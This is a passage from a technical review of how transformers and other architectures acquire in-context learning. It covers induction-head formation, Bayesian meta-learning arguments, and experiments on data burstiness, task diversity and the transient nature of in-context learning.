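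Wang and colleagues also show that extra first-layer heads could let the model match on several preceding tokens instead of one. Redwood's team found that real induction heads sometimes do this. Wang and colleagues show that feed-forward layers could also let the model match words more loosely, such as a word with its synonym or even its antonym.

### What gradient descent finds, and how quickly

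A construction is useful to a network only if training reaches it. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied training on data where stored knowledge and contextual knowledge both help. They generated each token from one of two kinds of bigram table, where a bigram table lists how often one token follows another. The global table is the same for every sequence, so a network can store it in its weights. The other kind is specific to each sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. A simplified two-layer transformer learned the global bigrams quickly and more slowly developed an induction head for the sequence-specific ones. Sanford and colleagues report that one-layer transformers were hard to train on this kind of task.

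Bietti and colleagues analyse the weight matrices as associative memories. If the vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other, then multiplying $u_j$ by the matrix $W=\sum_k v_k u_k^\top$ gives approximately $v_j$, so the matrix stores the pairs $(u_k, v_k)$. Gradient descent is well suited to storing pairs this way because each update to a matrix is also a sum of products of the form $v u^\top$.

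*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) derives how an idealised network of this kind combines information from the context with memorised bigram statistics. The network scores each candidate token by adding a term from the context to the logarithm of the token's global bigram probability, so a strong regularity in the language can outweigh the evidence from the context.

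To prove anything about the timing, theorists have had to simplify much further. Wang and colleagues study a two-layer network with six trainable numbers, in which each token is a single value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The network has to produce two outputs, one of which is the answer an induction head would give. The other, which they call a 4-gram, is a copy of the token two places before the current one, and it has $\alpha$ times as much weight in the target as the induction head's answer. They train the first layer alone until it attends only to the previous token, then freeze it and train the second layer.

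Within a time that doesn't depend on the length $L$ of the sequence, the network removes at least 99% of its error on the 4-gram while at least 99% of its error on induction remains. Then comes a plateau, whose duration is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the initial weights and $w$ is how sharply the target distinguishes a match from a non-match. After the plateau, the induction error drops suddenly. If the 4-gram carries three times the weight of induction instead of the same weight, the plateau lasts about four times as long.

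The formula reflects two causes. First, the score for a match depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, both of which start near zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the two grow exponentially, but the loss shows no visible change for a long time. The copying head's score, by contrast, depends directly on a single parameter, which changes at full speed from the start. Second, the induction part makes up only a small share of the initial loss, and that share shrinks as $L$ grows.

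The architecture does cause this effect, but the effect delays in-context learning. Attention compares tokens by multiplying a query with a key, and this multiplication makes the comparison slow to learn at first. Wang and colleagues prove that the network learns to look up tokens by position before it learns to look them up by content. Their theorem is weaker evidence on whether transformers prefer context to memory, because the 4-gram here only copies from a fixed position and contains nothing to memorise.

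Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, remove the competing target and train both layers together. Each sequence has $N$ item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and the network must give that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence, so the network can get the answer only from the context. The network has two attention layers with one head each, and it keeps each layer's output separate from its input instead of adding the two. With vectors of dimension $D$, it has $28D^2$ parameters, or about 115,000 for $D=64$.

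They prove that training explores only 19 dimensions of this space. The proof assumes that all weights start at exactly zero, that each gradient averages over the entire data distribution, and that the data are isotropic, which means that rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position vectors, leaves the distribution unchanged. Any rotation that leaves the distribution unchanged must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Since the rotation acts on each block of the gradient, each block must be a matrix that every such rotation leaves unchanged. The only such matrices are multiples of the identity matrix or of one other fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. Each block therefore reduces to one or two numbers, and there are 19 of these numbers in total, whatever the size of the network.

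Muşat and colleagues observed but did not prove that only three of the 19 dimensions matter. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label of the matching item, and the third copies that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. When the other 16 were frozen at zero, the head formed slightly sooner.

They prove how long each of these three parameters takes to pass 1/2 when no others are trainable and the items, labels and position vectors are all perpendicular to each other. The output parameter takes a time proportional to $N$. The two attention parameters and the head as a whole each take a time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to appear.

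The order in which the network learns explains the square. Before either layer has learned where to attend, attention returns an average of everything in the context. That average includes the right label at a strength of about $1/N$, so the network first learns to output the average, much like the crude copying in one-layer models. The second layer benefits from attending to the right place only after this step. To attend there, it has to rely on the untrained first layer, which retrieves each label's item at a strength of about $1/N$, and the two weak signals multiply. The first layer learns last, and it learns quickly once the rest is in place.

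Wang and colleagues impose the opposite order by training the first layer in advance. This removes one of the two weak signals, which probably explains why their plateau grows only in proportion to sequence length, although their data and target also differ.

### How far the simplified models are from real ones

The training theorems leave out much of what a language model does. Its weights start at random values, all its layers train at once on small batches, and it has to store facts and grammar in the same weights it uses to look things up. Real text is also far from isotropic, since some words are thousands of times more common than others, and a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Muşat and colleagues suggest that such clustering shortens the effective context, which under their theory would make induction heads form faster. They tested the quadratic law on their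 own simplified network, so it remains a conjecture for language models.

Some of these findings hold in less artificial conditions. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions. Each layer ended up dominated by a single simple pattern, which in the first layer was attending to the previous position. In a more demanding test, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) trains transformers with the Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs, including their feed-forward layers, on a task that cannot be solved by memorising.

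In their task, the context is a list of independent Gaussian vectors. The experimenters pick one at a random position and make the final vector a noisy, transformed version of it. The network has to find this match and output the vector right after it. Memorized associations don't help, because the vector to be copied is independent of the one before it. The network can identify the match only by its correlation with the final vector. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context up to 1,024 vectors. Networks failed to learn the task in some settings, but whenever one solved it, previous-token heads and induction heads formed just as the loss fell.

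The learned circuit also worked on other data. The researchers froze a trained network's internal layers and fitted only new input and output layers for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The adapted network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a network trained from scratch.

Gonon and colleagues prove their theorem for a much smaller model, with a frozen previous-token head and a fixed output map, trained on noiseless data. Only the matrix that compares the query with earlier vectors can change. For each wrong position, the margin is the true match's score minus that position's score. If training drives the loss to zero and some further technical conditions hold, the matrix turns towards the direction that maximises the smallest margin for its size. Its size grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so attention becomes more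 concentrated on the match, but slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the size of the matrix. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In some configurations the matrix had not settled into the predicted direction when training stopped, and the researchers don't know whether it would have.

### What the objective rewards

All these results concern attention. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had already given a reason to expect in-context learning that doesn't depend on it. Suppose training works by picking a task at random, generating a sequence from it and scoring the network's prediction of each observation with the same loss as in language modelling. The network sees the sequence but isn't told the task. Write $\theta$ for the task. The predictions with the lowest average loss are then

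$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,P(x_{n+1}\mid \theta, x_{1:n}).$$

The best predictor calculates each task's probability given the observations so far, then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. This is Bayesian updating, with the mix of training tasks as the prior.

A coin makes this concrete. In each training sequence the experimenter takes a new coin, whose probability of heads $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and tosses it repeatedly. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the best probability for another head is

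$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}=\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Before any toss this is 1/2, and after three heads in a row it is 4/5, or 0.8.

The network can learn this behaviour without having Bayes' rule built in. Over all the coins, a quarter of the sequences begin with three heads and a fifth begin with four, so 80% of the sequences that begin with three heads continue with another. After three heads, predicting 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69 nats, and predicting 0.8 gives 0.50, the lowest possible. Gradient descent on the average loss pushes the network towards 0.8 because that is how often a fourth head follows. The same applies to every other history of tosses, and a network whose predictions match the frequencies after every history behaves like a Bayesian.

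The mixture of tasks determines what kind of learning this produces. If every training coin landed heads 70% of the time, the best prediction would be 0.7 after any sequence of tosses, and the network could store that number in its weights. If there were two equally common coins, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, three heads would make the second coin 96% likely, and the best prediction would be about 0.88. But the prediction would not fall below 0.3 even after a hundred tails, because the network would only be recognising which of the two familiar coins it had. Training would favour a rule that adapts to new coins only if the training coins covered a wide range of probabilities. The objective and the architecture could be identical in all three cases, so on this argument the data determine whether a network memorises, recognises or learns.

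Attention does not appear in the derivation, and Ortega and colleagues illustrated the coin example with an LSTM, a recurrent network. Their result requires that the network can represent the Bayesian predictor, that it has enough memory to track what matters about the past, and that training finds the minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption".

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on LSTMs in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits (in which the network repeatedly picks one of two options with unknown payoffs), all simple enough that they could compute the best possible behaviour. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from this optimum, except when the networks had too little memory. Ten separate training runs on a task converged on the same behaviour.

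Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks for the quantities that a Bayesian would track, by fitting a map between those quantities and an LSTM's internal state. The outputs matched well after the mapping. The match between the states is weaker evidence, because the states of trained networks often matched no better than those of untrained ones.

### Where the two accounts disagree

If the objective alone pushes networks towards Bayesian prediction, then induction heads may just be how attention implements it, and a recurrent network should implement it some other way. For example, suppose each sequence comes from its own random bigram table over $V$ tokens, with all tables equally likely. By the same reasoning as for the coin, the best estimate of the probability that B follows A is the number of times B has followed A plus one, divided by the number of times any token has followed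 A plus $V$. An induction head that attends equally to every token after an earlier A computes nearly this ratio. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes related work by Nichani and colleagues in which transformers trained by gradient descent learn induction heads that estimate such probabilities and in effect implement the Bayes-optimal estimator.

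But the Bayesian argument assumes the network has enough memory, and architectures differ a great deal in how they provide it. Predicting the coin requires only two counts, which is why a small LSTM can do it. Induction requires much more memory. Suppose a text pairs $k$ different tokens with one bit each, then repeats one of those tokens, and the network must predict its bit. Any of the tokens could be repeated, so a recurrent network's memory must hold at least $k$ bits before the repeat. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, and it can search that memory when the token is repeated.

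The Bayesian argument also assumes that training has finished. Two networks with the same ideal predictor may still differ after any practical amount of training, because one of them is still on its plateau. Gonon and colleagues found a gap of this general kind on their task. A recurrent network and three other designs without attention stayed at a much higher loss than transformers of the same size, even when trained for 30 times as many steps.

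So the theories conflict less than they first seem to, and together they make a testable prediction. Recurrent networks and transformers should learn in context about equally well when a short summary of the past is enough, as with the coin. But transformers should have an advantage when the network has to keep many separate associations available, and that advantage should grow as the number of associations increases beyond what the recurrent network can store.

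## Experiments that change the data and the length of training

If the Bayesian argument is right, the same transformer should memorise, recognise or learn depending on its training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested this with a task that a network can usually solve either from memory or from the context. They then used separate tests to find out which of the two the network had learned to do.

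### One task with two solutions

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label. A training sequence consists of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network has to predict.

In the sequences that Chan and colleagues call bursty, the query's class appears three times among the eight drawings, so the network can find a similar drawing and copy its label. (A second class also appears three times, so giving the most frequent label doesn't work.) But each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could instead ignore the context and memorise the labels. Ordinary meta-training makes memorisation useless by reshuffling the labels for every sequence. In the remaining, non-bursty sequences, the drawings come at random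 from the whole collection, so the query's class is almost never among them and the network has to rely on labels it has memorised.

The test for in-context learning uses two characters that the network never saw in training. The context contains four drawings of each, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the two characters, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The test for in-weights learning uses characters from training with their usual labels, but the query's character doesn't appear in the context. Random guessing on this test is right 1 time in 1,600.

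Both strategies give the right answer on bursty sequences, so training could have produced either one. The tests measure which one it produced.

### Bursts, rare classes and skewed frequencies

Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters for 500,000 steps, changing one property of the data at a time. Raising the share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. With the bursty share fixed at 90%, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and raising it to 12,800 strengthened them. They made the extra classes by rotating and flipping the characters. Some characters look the same after a flip, so a few drawings had more than one label, which may have contributed to the effect.

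The network with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise even after the same number of exposures per class, so the fact that each class appears less often does not fully explain its weaker memory. Variation within a class also mattered. The network relied more on memory when every class had a single fixed image, and more on context when each had 20 different drawings. This surprised the researchers, because varied drawings make both strategies harder, although they make memorising harder by a larger amount.

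In these experiments all classes were equally common, and no network was good at both kinds of learning. Word frequencies in real text are skewed and roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the class of rank $x$ has probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1 for natural languages. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha=1$, the ten most common classes have about 29% of the total probability, and the rest is spread over thousands of rare classes. With $\alpha=3$, the top three classes have 97%.

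Chan and colleagues found that networks trained with $\alpha=0$ learned only in context. As the skew increased, in-context learning weakened and memory for the common classes improved. At $\alpha=1$ the networks did well on both tests, though they never memorised the rare classes. However, the in-context test compares the network's scores for only the two labels in the context. When the researchers allowed any label as an answer, the networks trained with $\alpha=1$ did worse, because they were less likely to give either label from the context.

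Transformers trained on data without bursts or without many classes did not learn in context. Recurrent networks failed to do so even on data with both features, which is relevant to the comparative reading. For the preference reading, the relevant finding is that the same architecture produced either strategy, depending on the data.

### A race between memory and context

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, found the same pattern in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by a feed-forward classifier. He replaced the characters with clusters of random points and assigned each cluster one of 32 labels. More bursts, more classes and more variation within classes all favoured using context over memory, and $\alpha=1$ again produced both abilities.

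He suggests that the two strategies develop side by side at different speeds until the loss is near zero, when both stop because there are no errors left to learn from. More classes slow down memorising, and more examples of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning. With Zipfian data, the network memorises the common classes early because it sees them so often. The rare classes still cause errors, which drive in-context learning, and once that works, no errors are left to drive memorising them. This would explain why Chan and colleagues' networks never memorised the rare classes.

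Reddy's network always ended up memorising if any of the training sequences weren't bursty. This makes sense, since the network can't solve those sequences from the context. But Chan and colleagues saw in-context learning even when 10% of the training sequences weren't bursty, perhaps because they stopped training before memorising worked as well as using the context.

In-context learning also arrived abruptly. In runs where most sequences used new classes with random labels, accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick any label from the context, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% when an induction head formed, much like the phase change in text models. To test whether the slow stage was necessary, Reddy built a simplified network with three attention parameters and fixed at zero the one that lets the query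 attend to labels in general. The jump still occurred. He attributes the jump to a chain of operations that the network has to learn one after another, in line with the theories about products of weak signals.

### How many tasks does a transformer need?

Researchers can calculate the best possible predictor for linear regression, which they can't do for handwritten characters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example has a random input $x$ and the output $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. A transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained the transformer on only those, and tested it on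 new vectors from the same distribution.

They compared it with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has stored the $M$ training vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This is the Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior, so no predictor can have a lower training loss. The general predictor is ridge regression, $\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. It is optimal when $w$ could be any vector from the Gaussian distribution.

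Suppose, in one dimension, that the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and −1, and a new task has slope 2. After two examples with $x=1$ and $y=2$, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1, the closest one it has stored. Ridge regression estimates $4/2.25$, or about 1.78. With more examples, ridge regression gets closer to 2, while the memorising predictor stays at 1.

Both predictors use the context, so "memorising" means something different here from what it meant with the characters. The memorising predictor does task recognition, and the general one does task learning.

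With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences while keeping the tasks the same. With up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra training brought the network closer to the memorising predictor, as one would expect, since that predictor has the lowest training loss. With $2^{15}$ tasks or more, extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. The network had not lacked practice on individual tasks, since a standard run has 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of $2^{15}$ tasks.

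This is some of the best evidence for the preference reading, since the network learned the general solution even though another solution had lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect some implicit regularisation, meaning that training favours certain solutions without being explicitly designed to.

A less interesting explanation is that the network can't store that many vectors. The evidence is mixed. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, as expected if capacity were the limit. But widening the larger transformer made no difference. The researchers also built a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which stores each vector only approximately, and chose the blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so it wasn't just memorising imprecisely. Training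 the smaller transformer four times as long didn't change its threshold, so the lower threshold wasn't due to too little training.

Within the range where size mattered, larger networks needed more varied training than smaller ones before they generalised. This fits poorly with the expectation that larger transformers are more natural meta-learners.

### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some of their networks lost in-context learning during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made every training sequence bursty, so that a network could solve the whole task from context. They ran most experiments for 50 million steps, 100 times as long as the original ones. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined, but the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched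 only the loss would have missed the decline.

Making the network deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline. More classes slowed it, as did moderately skewed frequencies ($\alpha=1$), but in-context learning never appeared with $\alpha=2$. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens, and in-context learning faded even sooner. They didn't test language models, but they suggest that nobody had documented fading in them because text has many rare words and a Zipfian skew, which would delay it.

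Singh and colleagues guess that a network stops copying labels from the context, even though this works, because attention never matches items perfectly, since the softmax always leaves some weight on the wrong ones. The loss keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the right answer, so a memorised label can eventually do slightly better than a copied one.

In-context learning and memorising also seem to compete for the network's capacity. In-context learning declined more slowly in wider networks, even though extra width didn't consistently improve it when Singh and colleagues trained for in-context learning alone. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as they trained, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising does. Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder also helped,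 but applying it only to attention didn't. Other research has located stored facts in feed-forward layers, so the penalty probably worked by making memorising harder.

### Why it fades in some cases and lasts in others

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* links fading to the number of training tasks. Its two-layer transformer was trained on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains, each with ten states. The network can memorise, by recognising the chain and retrieving its stored transition probabilities, or generalise, by counting the transitions in the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen.

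The network's behaviour changed at two thresholds in the number of chains, $K$. Below the first, it memorised the chains without ever learning to count transitions. Above the first, it learned to count before it could memorise, and the time this took didn't depend on $K$. Between the two thresholds, it later switched from counting to memorising, much as in-context learning faded in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The counting stage lasted longer as $K$ approached the second threshold, $K_2^*$, roughly in proportion to $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$, so halving the distance made it about four times as long. Above $K_2^*$, the network appears to generalise indefinitely.

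Gibson, Cui and Reddy, who ran these experiments, attribute the first threshold to speed and the second to capacity. Above the second threshold, the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already argued that speed matters. If both explanations are right, a network that generalises at the end of a training run may be unable to memorise, or it may not have trained for long enough to do so. More training would reverse the result only in the latter case.

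Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain a transformer's choice of strategy as a trade-off between how well the strategy fits the data and how complex it is. This trade-off could produce fading. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per sequence compared with the general rule, but carries a complexity penalty of 1,000 nats because it needs a long table. The trade-off then favours the general rule for the first 100,000 sequences and memorising after that. More tasks postpone the switch by making the table longer and its advantage smaller, since a dense enough set of training tasks looks much like the full distribution.

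### Competitors that share a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer attention-only transformer to see what happens inside. They used 12,800 classes and only two labelled drawings before the query. Their tests distinguish three strategies. In the table, the network has learned in training that X has label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. The query is always X, and the network must answer with one of the two labels in the context, except in the last column, which shows what pure memory would retrieve.

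| Context | Learning from context | Hybrid | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 (labels swapped) | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 (new labels) | 0 | guess | 24 |
| Z 24, Y 25 (right label, no X) | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Y 25, Z 26 (neither) | guess | guess | 24 |

After in-context learning had faded, the network still did barely better than chance in the last case, so it had not simply memorised the labels. It had learned the hybrid strategy, which uses memory to decide which label in the context belongs to the query. It got 98.7% right when the correct label was in the context but next to the wrong drawing.

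The hybrid strategy reuses the second layer of the induction circuit almost unchanged, but the previous-token heads in the first layer start attending to their own position. Each label then carries information only about itself rather than the drawing before it. The second layer still finds the label that matches the query and copies it.

This sharing helps in-context learning appear. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, and it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. Because that layer had once been part of an in-context learner, they also tried second layers from a network trained only on data that required the hybrid. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences worked, but earlier and later ones didn't.

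They summarise the interaction in a small model, with the loss

$$\big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first-layer part of in-context learning, and $d$ for the first-layer part of the hybrid. Stars mark the values to be learned. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all its parts are right. The last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of that competition, not the Zipf exponent, and $\mu$ is the small long-run disadvantage of in-context learning. With 20 entries in $a$ and 160 in $d$, the model learns $a$ first and then loses it as $d$ catches up.

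If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays, which suggested a change to the data. Normally the query and the matching drawing in the context are drawn by different people, so they don't match exactly. Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023.

### Fine-tuning real language models

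All of these networks were small and learned artificial tasks from scratch. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied whether in-context learning survives further training in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four models on translating English into four languages, writing database queries, and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal commands). Each training item came with up to five worked examples, and the researchers varied how these related to the item.

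Models trained with randomly chosen examples gradually stopped using the context. To measure this in translation, Malu and colleagues placed a paraphrase of the test sentence, with the correct translation, among unrelated examples and scored how closely the model's output followed that translation. The score fell steadily during training. When a very similar example was available, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without examples in the context.

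With similar examples, the models kept using the context but learned less of the task in their weights. They were also more likely to copy blindly from the context. The researchers found this by shuffling the example translations so that they no longer matched their sentences. Mixing related and unrelated examples, both within and between contexts, preserved both kinds of learning without the blind copying.

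Models keep using the context if it regularly contains something relevant, which agrees with what Chan and colleagues found about bursts. But these models could already learn in context before the experiment began, so the results concern how models keep the ability, not how they first acquire it.

### Is a head start a bias?

Transformers do not always learn in context rather than memorise. They memorise when the training data has few classes or very skewed class frequencies. Even under conditions that favour in-context learning, they may gradually rely on it less if training continues.

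A defender of the claim could accept this and reply that in-context learning often develops first, which is itself a kind of bias. If two strategies both solve a task, the one that training reaches sooner can remove the errors that would have led the other to develop. Training also has to stop at some point, so people may use a model whose strategy would fade only after a hundred times as many steps.

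Decent evidence supports this reply. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in-context learning appeared before the hybrid strategy on bursty data, and it persisted when the data made both strategies equally accurate. Reddy's account of Zipfian data also depends on in-context learning stopping the memorisation of rare classes. Raventós and colleagues' result goes somewhat further, because their transformers kept the general solution through long training even though it had a higher loss than memorising.

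But in-context learning's head start also depends on the data. Singh and colleagues took a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy and continued training it, this time on bursty data, and in-context learning never appeared. On data that only in-context learning could solve, it developed slowly unless the network was given a second layer from elsewhere. In-context learning appears quickly when the data contain bursts and many rare classes, which also make a slower strategy partly useful, so it isn't simply the easiest thing for a transformer to learn. Ordinary text has bursts and many rare words, so the tendency might still be fairly reliable in language models, even though it depends on the data.

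These experiments mostly held the architecture fixed, so it is harder to say whether the head start comes from the transformer architecture. The experiments that did vary it suggest that small design changes matter. Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer attention-only transformer can learn the hybrid strategy. But it has no earlier layer to build an induction head from, so on the same data it would have no head start in that kind of in-context learning.

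## Experiments that compare architectures on the same tasks

The most direct way to test whether the tendency to meta-learn is specific to transformers is to change the network while keeping the data and training objective fixed. Chan and colleagues did this in 2022 with a handwritten-character task in which a network can either memorise the labels or copy them from the context. Their recurrent networks never learned to copy. A year later, other researchers got thirteen different architectures to learn in context under at least some conditions. The usual explanation for the difference is that some tasks need far more memory than others. This accounts for much of the difference, but it doesn't show which architectures tend to memorise rather than learn from the context.

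### Recurrent networks that never learned in context

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with either an LSTM or a plain recurrent network, which lacks the LSTM's gates for controlling what its memory keeps. They trained 2-layer and 12-layer versions of each network, running each version 15 times with randomly drawn learning rates and warm-up periods. The training data had 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences, a mixture on which transformers had learned in context. In all 60 runs, accuracy on new characters stayed at or below the 50% expected from guessing.

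The paper describes the networks as matched for size, but the match was rough. The 12-layer transformer had 831,479 parameters and the 12-layer LSTM had 627,959, about a quarter fewer. The 2-layer versions were closer in size (331,639 and 297,719), and the LSTM failed there too, so size probably isn't why it failed.

The tuning is a bigger worry, because most of the fifteen runs per version may have had little chance of succeeding. The search drew each run's peak learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about a quarter of the draws, or roughly four runs per version, would fall between 0.0001 and 0.001, the range in which recurrent networks later succeeded on this task.

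The recurrent networks were also no better at memorising. Chan and colleagues say in their main text that the transformer outperformed them at in-weights learning, but in their appendix they say only that it was similar or slightly better. They argue that recurrent networks therefore can't simply be more biased towards memory. That is a fair argument, but the result also makes the recurrent networks' failure harder to interpret. A network that learns neither strategy well may be hard to train on this task, in which case its failure is little evidence of which strategy it would tend to learn.

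### Thirteen architectures and one choice

*Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated the experiment with thirteen architectures, all trained from scratch. Two are transformers, based on GPT-2 and Llama 2. Three are recurrent networks (a plain one, an LSTM, and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM). Two are convolutional networks (LightConv and DynamicConv), which combine each token with a window of earlier ones. The other six, S4, H3, Hyena, Mamba, RetNet and RWKV, are newer designs meant to handle long sequences with less computation than transformers.

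They trained 1,512 networks, varying the learning rate, depth, random seed and share of bursty sequences. The test for in-context learning was the same as before, so a network that ignored the context would score about 50%. Every run reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training data. This removes the ambiguity in the earlier comparison, because a network that failed the test must have learned the training task by memorising.

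No architecture learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty. The second column of the table below gives the lowest share of bursty sequences at which each architecture typically learned in context, judging by the average over its runs. The other columns track each architecture's best run with 90% bursty sequences, measured every 10,000 steps.

| Architecture | Bursty share needed | Best accuracy | Accuracy after 100,000 steps |
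|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (transformer) | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Hyena | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-2 (transformer) | 90% | 94% | 70% |
| Mamba | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| H3 | 90% | 93% | 84% |
| RWKV | 90% | 79% | 55% |
| RetNet | rarely at any share | 88% | 80% |
| GRU | rarely at any share | 82% | 57% |
| Plain recurrent network | rarely at any share | 68% | 53% |
| LSTM | rarely at any share | 67% | 48% |
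| S4 | rarely at any share | 56% | 50% |
| DynamicConv | rarely at any share | 55% | 53% |
| LightConv | never | 54% | 50% |

(The values for the last three are close enough to 50% to be noise. With only bursty sequences, S4 and DynamicConv did learn in context in their best runs, but LightConv still didn't.)

The averages show how strong the preference was. When all sequences were bursty, networks with the Llama 2 design finished at an average of 94%, and those with the GPT-2 design at 89%. When half were bursty, the Llama 2 design peaked at an average of 77% and then fell to 62%. The GPT-2 design showed no such preference.

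A network can't solve a non-bursty sequence from the context, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy on a mix of bursty and non-bursty sequences must have memorised the labels. With 50% or 90% bursty sequences, the test measures whether a network also learns to use the context. A network can succeed with either strategy alone only when every sequence is bursty. In that condition, the two transformers, Hyena, Mamba, H3 and RWKV leaned towards the context, while RetNet, S4, the convolutional networks and the recurrent networks strongly favoured memory.

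This is the best available test of the preference and comparative readings together, and transformers did not stand out in it. Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, favoured context at least as readily as the GPT-2 design. Four of the eleven alternatives behaved broadly like transformers.

The two transformers also differed from each other. This surprised Lee and colleagues, who suggest that the difference comes from how the designs represent position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, while Llama 2 rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes it easy for attention to depend on the distance between two tokens. This is a reasonable guess, since copying a label means finding the token right after a matching drawing. But the two designs also have different feed-forward layers, and the researchers didn't test the rotation separately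 on this task.

Lee and colleagues found some recurrent networks that learned in context, which contradicts Chan and colleagues. In their best runs, all three kinds did so when 90% or 100% of the sequences were bursty, and a GRU did so to some extent at 50%. On average the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the exceptions to luck in their search over settings. Both studies may therefore be right that recurrent networks typically fail to learn in context, and Chan and colleagues were wrong only in suggesting that they always fail.

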